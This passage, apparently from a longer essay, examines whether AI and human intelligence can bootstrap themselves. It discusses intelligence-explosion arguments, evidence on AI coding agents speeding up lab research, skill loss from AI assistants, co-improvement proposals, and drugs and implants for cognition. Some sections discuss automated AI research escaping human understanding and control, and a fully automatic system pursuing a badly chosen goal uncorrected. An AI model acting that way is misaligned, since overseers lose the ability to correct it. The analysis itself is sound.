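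*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three futures for AI that roughly match these cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes far more effort than the last. If 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of ln(1,000), or 6.908, then adding that improvement to the original effort raises the figure only to 6.915. Millions of minds like that of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one did, and attempts to raise human intelligence with drugs, implants or genes would also fail. In the "intelligence combustion", k stays slightly above 1 and growth continues roughly as the world economy has grown. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and one AI surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky expected AI to take the third path because a machine could use its gains to enlarge and speed up its own mind, which people have never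 been able to do.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to p = 1 if every round takes the same time. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, reaching 100 times the original level takes 49 generations. The thesis has to hold only up to that level, and Chalmers points out that it need not hold for every possible mind or without limit.

He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but thought a 10 per cent gain in ability would more probably lead to a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. His evidence was that small differences between people can make a huge difference to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Turing is famous because his work succeeded, and building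 a computer also took a long line of earlier mathematicians and engineers. If Hanson was right about the thousands of small insights, comparing Turing with an average person exaggerates how much one person's ability contributed.

The value of p also depends on how people measure ability. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Growth from 10 to 100 to 1,000 is exponential, but the logarithm goes from 1 to 2 to 3. He therefore wanted a scale that matches reasonably well what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. This helps rule out strange scales but leaves plenty of room for dispute.

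### Is science speeding up?

In the 2017 essay that Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, François Chollet also argued that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years, yet its problem-solving ability has grown only linearly. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He considered this normal because when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks. For example, as knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and specialise more narrowly, and better components are harder to coordinate.

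Yudkowsky answered that the exponential growth of the world economy's output refutes the general claim. When people run into a bottleneck, they work on it, which is why the economy didn't stop growing when it reached the limits of medieval farming. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed bureaucracies that get in their own way and newborns having to learn everything from the beginning.

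Chollet and Yudkowsky were partly measuring different things. Chollet was judging how important discoveries were, while Yudkowsky was pointing to goods and services, which also grow when there are more people and machines. Neither measure shows whether a fixed number of people would find improvements faster as they became more capable. Answering that requires comparing the progress with the effort that went into it.

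*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much progress a given amount of research produces. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, which looks like steady exponential progress. But by the 2010s, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the progress produced by a given amount of research fell by half roughly every 13 years. Progress kept its pace because the research effort kept growing, which explains how Chollet and Yudkowsky could both have a point.

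The chip figures also allow a rough estimate of what a self-sustaining loop would need. Effort rose 18-fold over that period while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more effort than the last. If every doubling had also made the researchers 15 per cent more productive, a constant number of them could have kept up the pace. In the reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research by a factor of five at most, which is at most about 17 per cent for each of the ten or so doublings. The guess is about AI research and nobody has tested it, but its closeness to the required 15 per cent is at least a reason not to assume that k is far from 1 in either direction.

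In the same reply, Yudkowsky also guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but had only ordinary computers. By the bottleneck formula, thinking would then make up about 98 per cent of the work. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If he was right, making researchers cleverer would hardly help, and the loop would have to improve their surroundings instead.

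Falling research productivity is a problem for human groups because they cannot copy their best members. A country can train more scientists for a while, but each one takes decades to raise and educate. To keep the same pace, a small group has to raise its existing members' productivity enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

The evidence on brains is a little more encouraging. Yudkowsky pointed out that human evolution did not slow down as our ancestors became cleverer. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also didn't require an enormous brain, since ours is only about three times as big as expected for a primate of our size. He concluded that better brains had not been getting harder to find, at least up to the human level. He later called one version of this comparison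 "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution also had millions of years, and natural selection eliminated the failures, so its record is a poor guide to what surgeons or geneticists can do in a few decades.

### Time per round

The return factor gives the size of the next gain but not how long it takes. A method that makes people 10 per cent more capable every month doubles their ability in a little over seven months and more than triples it within a year. A method that does the same every 25 years takes about 180 years to double their ability, and after a century they are only 46 per cent more capable. Becoming 100 times as capable takes 49 rounds, which is about four years with the monthly method and more than 1,200 with the other. Twenty-five years is roughly a human generation, so any method that waits for children to grow up is very slow even if its gains compound perfectly.

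Monthly rounds also leave little time for testing. If a proper trial takes a year, a group working in monthly rounds has to adopt most changes without one.

Machines might complete each round of improvement faster than the last. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which computers design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit within four years. He adds that the laws of physics would eventually stop this. People can shorten their rounds with quicker tests and better tools, but their neurons don't fire faster after each successful round.

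Fermi's pile shows how the slowest part of a loop can limit its growth. According to Yudkowsky, about 0.6 per cent of the pile's neutrons came out late, when fragments of the split atoms decayed. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. The reaction depended on these late neutrons, so its output took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

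A research group could be in the same position. Suppose its quick gains, from new software and working methods, have a return factor of 0.9, and training recruits who go on to improve those methods adds another 0.15. The total is 1.05, so the gains don't die out. But the quick rounds alone multiply any gain by at most ten before they fade. The recruits then turn 15 per cent of the result into new gains, which makes 1.5 times the original. If training takes six years, the gains therefore grow by half only once every six years.

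## AI assistants as the present form of the tool loop

Programmers at AI laboratories now work much as Engelbart recommended. They use AI to write software, much of it for training and testing the next AI. Their main tool is the coding agent, an AI system that can read a large program, change it, run tests and try again when a test fails. Engelbart started with programmers partly because his own research needed so much programming, and AI research needs even more.

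Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a good example because its developers also use it. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to Codex's public code between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours.

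These estimates probably exaggerate the gain. A change that took a week to write can arrive on a single day. An agent may write a longer program than a person would have, and the extra length takes more hours to reproduce. People also give agents jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, which saves no time.

For the loop to bootstrap, each round also has to make the next one quicker. If the loop is supposed to raise human intelligence, the people in it should become more able too, or at least no less able.

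### Do programmers work faster?

The best-known trial is now dated because it used the AI of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, so that each developer worked both ways, and then compared how long the work took.

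Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. The margin of error ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the result ruled out anything like the gain they believed in.

The METR developers were experts working on code they knew well, which left the AI little to add. A newcomer to the same project might have worked faster with it. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more worrying for bootstrapping than the slowdown, because better AI can fix the slowdown. Engelbart expected his programmers to notice their progress without refined measurement, but METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

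METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the results were unreliable because people had become too attached to AI to work without it. More developers than before refused to do half their tasks by hand, though the pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants admitted to holding back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

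The people and tasks missing from the experiment were mostly those with the most to gain, so it probably understates the benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but could not say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall gain of 6 per cent. The gain rose to 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their expectations had some predictive value. The developer who benefited most gained about 25 per cent.

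Other methods don't require anybody to give up AI. O'Reilly describes a survey in which 132 of Anthropic's engineers reported a 50 per cent productivity boost. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR (2026) also collected 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent, had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared this with the time the staff had spent. The table puts these results on one scale, where 1 means AI made no difference.

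| Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of tasks, 16 developers | Early 2025 | 0.84 |
| Random assignment, ten of the same developers | Late 2025 | 1.22 |
| Random assignment, 47 new developers | Late 2025 | 1.04 |
| Anthropic engineers' own estimates | Late 2025 | 1.5 |
| AI's estimates of time saved, seven METR staff | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 |
| Survey respondents' own estimates | March 2026 | 2 |

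The later figures are for better AI, so some of the rise is probably real. But the estimates also get larger as the methods get weaker. Neither of the late-2025 randomized results is clearly different from 1. The figure of 13 covers only tasks people chose to give to an agent, and METR regards it as a rough upper limit on the true gain. The survey respondents, looking back, estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown that spring. Both could be right, since the respondents were different people and were judging value rather than time. Still, METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

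### From faster programming to faster progress

Even much faster programming can speed up AI research only to a limited extent, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. A laboratory's overall progress is therefore a better test of the loop than its programmers' speed.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although some parts were being automated. By then AI agents were writing most of the code in the company's working systems. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more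 computing power and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AI more of the credit the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI helped researchers to design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents also controlled part of the computing power for developing the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop ran on its own.

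The two accounts are mostly compatible, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster. Chip designers kept progress steady for decades only by employing far more researchers. If AI research is getting harder in the same way, DeepMind needs more effort each year just to keep its index rising steadily. AI may supply much of that extra effort, in which case progress would slow without it.

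They also cover different periods. Argon was the first of four Gemini 4 models, and the last came out on 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu could draw on several weeks of later work. He was also explaining why the launches came faster, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The four models made different trade-offs between speed and depth rather than each improving on the one before.

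Some disagreement remains, because DeepMind's report attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing power and organisation, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit for the series that Argon began. *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that AI development at the company was accelerating, and that researchers and models were building the next version together. Google has reasons to make its products sound impressive in an interview and to sound reassuring in a safety report. The report is better evidence about speed, because DeepMind had tracked its index over time, while Kavukcuoglu and Brin were giving their opinions.

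Evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results of a months-long investigation by METR's staff into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

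If progress doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast. If progress rose by 30 per cent, the bottom of the range, AI alone raised it by a little more than 15 per cent. DeepMind might not have noticed a gain that small in its own index, so the two laboratories may be less different than they look.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Anthropic itself expected a large effect. In early November it stated that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, which is for AI making progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,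 Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR, but didn't work on this assessment and had not seen the removed evidence.

Premise 4 therefore has some support, at least for laboratories where people and AI work together. It is harder to say whether the gains compound. Research could double in speed and then stay at that rate. That would be a single large improvement, of the kind that did not impress Yudkowsky in Engelbart's case. For the gains to compound, each new model has to speed up research by more than the last one did. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this. That is encouraging for the loop, but a comparison between two periods can't show how much the next model will add.

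The most likely bottleneck is research judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, but did much worse at designing new tests for AI. METR's employees considered none of these designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on coding problems because a computer can check each answer, but they have no such check for research judgement. For now people make most of these judgements, so the loop depends on how well they make them.

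### What people can do without the assistant

A person who works well with an assistant has more effective ability, and Engelbart would have counted that as a success. A writer doesn't have to write well with a pencil tied to a brick. But unlike a pencil, an assistant can do the thinking as well as the writing, and people get better at thinking by doing it. Someone also has to notice when the assistant is wrong. Researchers can test people without the assistant to find out whether they have kept their skills.

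Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did this with nearly a thousand students at a secondary school in Turkey. After a teacher explained a maths topic, the students practised it in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Some could also use an ordinary chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The rest used the same model, but it had been given correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Then everyone took an exam without AI.

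During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had never used AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. Students in the ordinary chatbot group had often just asked it for the answer, and did not think they had learned any less.

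The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but those students learned no more than students with a textbook. Practice scores were as misleading here as in working-memory training.

The students were teenagers with little reason to resist an easy answer, but adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with Trio, a library of ready-made code they had not used before. The half who had an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily have been luck. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, they averaged 50 per cent, while the others averaged 67 per cent.

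The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations. By the 16/d² rule, a trial needs about 30 people in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably. This trial had 26 in each group, so the true gap may well be smaller. The quiz also came too soon to show whether the gap lasts.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Programmers who handed over the coding, or who kept asking the AI to fix their errors, tended to score below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and solved the problems themselves, scored 65 per cent or more, about as well as people without AI. But the programmers chose their own approaches, so the higher scorers may simply have been more capable or curious to begin with.

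The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is unfortunate because people who work with coding agents spend much of their time looking for mistakes in code they did not write. At Google, for instance, a person still had to review every change an agent made before it went into the company's code. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise the AI but may lose those skills by relying on it. In a bootstrapping loop, the same people also have to check the next assistant.

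### Assistants that teach

An assistant can also be designed to build skill. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, had conflicting results.

The most encouraging result comes from *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. Students there typically take more than a year to improve that much. Google had an interest in the outcome because it makes the tutor, but the effect is large for such a short programme.

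Philip Oreopoulos and Chloe Low found a much smaller effect in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Their *One Click Away* (2026) describes a trial of Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with an AI tutor. Students made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. They seldom used the tutor, so the trial is weak evidence of how well it can teach.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied classes taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, a drop larger than the gain in Sierra Leone.

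A likely reason for the difference is that teachers in Sierra Leone decided when and how students used the tutor, while students in Tennessee could ignore it. But a tutor may also add more where good teaching is scarce, and an eight-week programme is easier to supervise than a whole university course. Three trials in such different places are not enough to separate these causes.

Together with the earlier experiments, they suggest that an assistant replaces a skill when it supplies the answer and the user moves on. It has a better chance of building the skill when the user has to attempt the problem first, gets a hint or an explanation, and then finishes the work. Even this may only prevent harm, as with the tutor in Turkey, so the designer still has to test people without the assistant.

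Experts can learn from AI too. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After AI surpassed the best humans, the players made better decisions and tried more new moves. An AI program rated the moves, so some of the improvement may be imitation of how AI plays. But the players could not consult a program during official games, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

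Go players have an unusually strong reason to learn because they have to compete alone. Programmers don't have to work alone, and their employers usually care more about when the program will be finished. Assistants that build skill also seem to help most with people who already learn well. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained the most. That would suit a small group of talented researchers, but it would also widen the gap between them and everyone else.

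None of these experiments tested the ability to find the next improvement, which is what bootstrapping needs most. A trial could give some AI researchers an assistant for a year, withhold it from others, and then ask both groups to choose and design experiments unaided. Few researchers would probably volunteer to go without the assistant, since METR had trouble finding developers who would give up AI for even half their tasks.

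### Co-improvement

Some AI researchers want to design the loop so that people improve along with the machines. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta propose building AI specifically to do research with people, which they call "co-improvement". They object to the goal of AI that improves itself with no humans involved. Humans and AI would together choose problems, invent methods, design and run experiments, and work out what went wrong. Each would improve the other's abilities, and the eventual result would be "co-superintelligence", in which people can do far more than they can now.

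They argue that having people and AI do research together would be both faster and safer. Major advances in AI took researchers years and many dead ends, so anything that makes research easier should bring the next advance sooner. People and AI are also good at different things. As for safety, people who take part in every step have more chances to notice that the research is going wrong, while a fully automatic system might pursue a badly chosen goal without anyone correcting it.

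Weston and Foerster's proposal, co-improvement, is close to Engelbart's plan, with AI as a colleague as well as a tool. They offer no experiment showing that it would be faster than AI improving itself, and their main reason for expecting this is that AI isn't yet mature enough to do so. That reason gets weaker each time co-improvement succeeds. They also expect AI to take on more of the work and outpace people in more and more areas, and the loop to end in a system that can improve itself.

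Critics can therefore object that co-improvement is only a stage on the way to full automation, as it was in chess. In the years after computers first beat the world champion, a person with a chess program could still beat the program alone. Programs then became so strong that a human partner could add little and might make the play worse.

A laboratory would feel pressure to remove people from its research well before they had nothing left to contribute. Suppose people do a tenth of the research and AI does the rest ten times as fast as people could. The human tenth then takes just over half of the total time. If AI becomes 100 times as fast as people, the human tenth takes 92 per cent of the time. The quickest way to speed up research is then to remove the people, even if their tenth includes the decisions that matter most.

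Weston and Foerster could reply that people can stay in charge without doing much of the work, as a ship's captain does. This is fair as long as researchers understand the plans they approve. If they don't, they no longer direct the research, even if they take part in every step. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues report that some experts fear this kind of outcome, in which automated research leaves people less able to understand and control AI. Others consider AI research tools a mundane extension of older software.

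The better reply is that people can keep up by becoming more able themselves, which is what makes co-improvement a form of intelligence augmentation. Weston and Foerster say much less about how to achieve this. To make AI a better research partner, they recommend new benchmarks for how well it collaborates, and training to raise its scores. They propose no comparable test for the human partner, so a laboratory could report excellent co-improvement when only the AI had improved.

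A few times a year, a laboratory could give its researchers a simple test without AI, asking them to find planted errors in code and predict the results of unpublished experiments. If their scores fell each year while their output with AI rose, the laboratory would know that they were relying more on AI as their own skills declined.

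## Changing, connecting and copying the brain

An AI assistant can help people achieve more without improving their native ability, and can even reduce that ability. A better brain, by contrast, would help a person with every task, including finding the next improvement. But improving the brain is difficult because evolution has already been refining it for millions of years.

### The evolutionary objection

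If a simple change to the brain could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have been born with it by chance. They would have had more surviving children, and by now everybody would have it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, turned this into a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The rule is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after an operation and then loses everything it gained. Yudkowsky compared the rule to Murphy's law, which has many exceptions but which engineers should know before they build a bridge.

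The essayist Gwern Branwen developed the idea in *The Algernon Argument* (2010) and used it to judge drugs and supplements. The rule allows for changes that are complicated, help only a little, or reduce the number of children a person has. A pill that is simple, powerful and free of side effects fits none of these exceptions, so anyone who claims to have one is probably wrong. Gwern accepts that correcting iodine and iron deficiencies has raised average IQ scores, perhaps by ten points. But people can correct a deficiency only once, and nutrition researchers have searched for decades without finding another that matters as much.

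One reply is that drugs might work only in combination. With 100 candidate drugs there are 2^100 possible mixtures, or about 10^30, and researchers have tried almost none of them. Gwern answered that a mixture is useless if nobody can find it. The research group with 20 settings faced the same problem, but here each test involves a person's brain.

The objection also assumes that evolution has had enough time. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, which takes 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed. An advantage of 1 per cent would cut this to about 23,000 years. So the objection is strong only against changes that would have helped our ancestors a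 great deal, which is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to add up many small gains.

Yudkowsky later also worried about making several changes in a row. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. A brain might tolerate one change but break at the third or the sixth, because each change takes it further from the conditions it evolved for. His example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome talk readily and are extremely friendly, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers, but they struggle with simple puzzles about shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that this is because the back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are spared, which gives frontal signals too much influence. If Deacon is right, enlarging the frontal lobes to make people cleverer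 might also change their personality.

If that argument is right, each round of bootstrapping in the same brain will be riskier than the last. This is only a prediction, and brains adapt well to some kinds of damage. People who lose one ability can sometimes use the same tissue for something else.

### When people can do better than evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the objection into a question about any proposed enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? They took the question seriously because even ordinary medicine, which only tries to repair the body, often does harm. But they saw good answers in some cases. Living conditions may have changed, people may want something that evolution did not favour, or evolution may have had no way to produce the improvement.

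The brain's energy supply is an example of how conditions have changed since humans evolved. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses 60 per cent. A hunter-gatherer whose brain used more energy would have had to find more food in a bad season. An adult today who burns 2,000 calories a day uses about 400 of them on the brain, so a brain that used a quarter more would need an extra 100, about as many as in one banana. If a treatment gave people more mental energy and its only drawback was that the brain needed more calories, past food shortages would explain why the same improvement had not evolved.

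The width of the birth canal has also limited the size of babies' heads. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a much wider pelvis would make walking harder. In the past, a mutation for larger heads would have killed some mothers and babies, but surgeons can now deliver large-headed babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore thought that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, would pass their test.

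It is harder to say how much such a treatment would help. If brain size caused all of the cited 0.33 correlation with cognitive ability, a brain one standard deviation larger would add about five IQ points. The gain may be smaller, because good nutrition and health in childhood could increase both brain size and ability. The treatment would also work only on babies, so the research group would wait about 25 years for its first improved member.

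Passing the test removes one reason to expect failure, but only if people know why the brain has the feature they want to change. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil let people sleep less. If sleep served only to save energy, this would be another worthwhile change now that food is plentiful. But sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and Sandberg advised caution. Their method therefore needs some theory, though far less than a complete theory of intelligence. It also leaves room for wishful thinking, because a determined enthusiast can usually invent a reason why a beneficial change didn't already evolve.

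Contraception is the clearest case of people wanting something that evolution did not favour. Humans did not evolve a switch for turning off their own fertility, for the obvious reason that it would have meant fewer children. A similar explanation may apply to mental stamina. Yudkowsky pointed out that people get bored and burn out when they put all their effort into one task, and suggested that this limits how much they can do for goals that don't help them have children. A mathematician who wants to spend ten years on one theorem could reasonably want to be less prone to boredom than people naturally are. But boredom may also be useful, for example by getting the mathematician to drop a hopeless problem.

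The appendix may be an example of something evolution could not remove but a surgeon can. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery and antibiotics this often killed people while they were young. But a smaller appendix seems to be more prone to infection, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that evolution could not get rid of it gradually, because each step would have made things worse. A surgeon can remove the whole organ at once. The same problem arises with the weekly reviews and written plans that help only when a group adopts both.

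Evolution could not have produced silicon chips, even if they would have been useful inside a skull. Bostrom and colleagues add the condition that evolution must also have been unable to achieve the same improvement by other means. If cells could have done what the chip does, we would still have to explain why they don't. This makes implants and copied brains easier to defend than pills, since a pill usually just increases or decreases something the brain already controls.

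### Stimulants and electrical stimulation

If the evolutionary objection is roughly right, drugs should help healthy people only a little, or help in one way and harm in another. Stimulants are a good test because millions of people take them and researchers have compared them with placebos many times.

The results mostly agree with the prediction. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled placebo-controlled studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall. Methylphenidate, prescribed for attention disorders under names such as Ritalin, improved it by 0.21, mostly through better recall and attention. Dexamphetamine had no reliable effect. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which covers 19 trials, puts the benefit of a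 single dose at 0.10.

These effects would equal 1.5 to about 3 IQ points, although the trials tested memory and attention more than general intelligence. By the 16/d² rule, a trial needs about 360 people per group to detect methylphenidate's benefit and 1,100 to detect modafinil's, or fewer if each person takes both the drug and the placebo at different times.

Some earlier estimates were much larger. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an effect of 1.4 standard deviations for methylphenidate, but concludes that drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a randomised trial of methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine, found small benefits on particular tasks. The researchers acknowledged that they had too few participants to compare the drugs properly.

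A drug can also make people feel better without improving their thinking. The study *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* tested a range of doses and many mental abilities, and found an improved sense of wellbeing but no cognitive benefit. Some tests were too easy for the well-educated participants, who scored near the maximum, so the study could have missed a small gain.

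Most of these trials used short, simple tasks, but Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used one closer to the hard problems that people meet at work. Forty adults each came to the laboratory four times and took methylphenidate, modafinil, dexamphetamine or a placebo, without knowing which. They then chose items to put in a knapsack, aiming for the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. This is difficult because a good choice depends on which other items are already in the bag. Participants found the best answer about half the time.

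The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. But they were no more likely to find the best answer, and the total value of their knapsacks was slightly lower. They moved more items in and out, and each move achieved less. The fall in quality was equivalent to making the problem one and a half steps harder on a scale from zero to four. The first full knapsack they put together was also closer to a random selection, which suggests they were working less systematically.

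The people whose moves had been most productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. This is a problem for bootstrapping, since a research group would presumably consist of good problem solvers. The trial was small, used single doses at the high end of the normal range, and can't show the effects of regular use. Bowman and colleagues also found that standard tests of attention, memory and planning did not predict how the drugs would affect someone's performance on the knapsack problem. A group that used those tests to choose its drugs might pick one that made its best members worse at the work.

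Stimulants can also raise the heart rate and blood pressure, suppress appetite and disturb sleep, and amphetamines can be addictive. A researcher who concentrates a little better in the afternoon but loses an hour's sleep that night may get less done over the week.

Electrical stimulation has also produced mixed results. The most common method passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure they analysed. Alternating currents, which researchers tune to match the brain's own rhythms, look more promising. Shrey Grover and colleagues gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 this treatment for 20 minutes a day, four days in a row, and some kinds of memory were still better a month later. The same group's 2023 meta-analysis of 102 studies found small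 to moderate benefits. But older people have often lost some memory, so helping them may be closer to repair than to enhancement.

Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh (2013) found that brain stimulation can involve a trade-off. Participants learned a set of made-up number symbols over several days. Stimulating a region towards the back of the brain helped them learn the symbols faster, but they then used them less automatically. Stimulating a region near the front slowed their learning but made their use of the symbols more automatic. A test of learning speed alone would have missed the drawback of stimulating the first region.

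Drugs and scalp currents are well suited to trial and error because they are quick to test and their effects can mostly be undone by stopping. Yet after decades of trials, the best give a healthy adult a few points at most, so writers who want much larger gains have turned to more drastic methods. The blogger tsvibt argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that people alive today can't work out how to make advanced AI turn out well, and wants to create people who can. The abilities tsvibt lists include wisdom, creativity and taste, and no stimulant trial has shown a gain in any of these.

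### What a faster connection could add

A brain implant records signals from nerve cells, sends signals to them, or does both. Enthusiasts often describe it as a way to bypass slow fingers and eyes. Bypassing them would help only to the extent that they are what slows people down.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second at five letters a word. Each letter of English carries about one bit, because readers can usually guess much of what comes next (after a "q", the "u" tells them almost nothing). So the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister reached similar figures for people solving Rubik's cubes and playing fast video games. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second,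 so the brain discards nearly all of it.

They concluded that somebody with an implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and might as well use a telephone. Even the slow connection Vinge imagined, at 100 bits a second, would be ten times faster than the typist could use. Reading has a similar limit. At 250 words a minute, a reader takes in about 20 bits of text a second, although the optic nerve can carry at least a million. Sending the text straight into the brain would not help people understand it faster.

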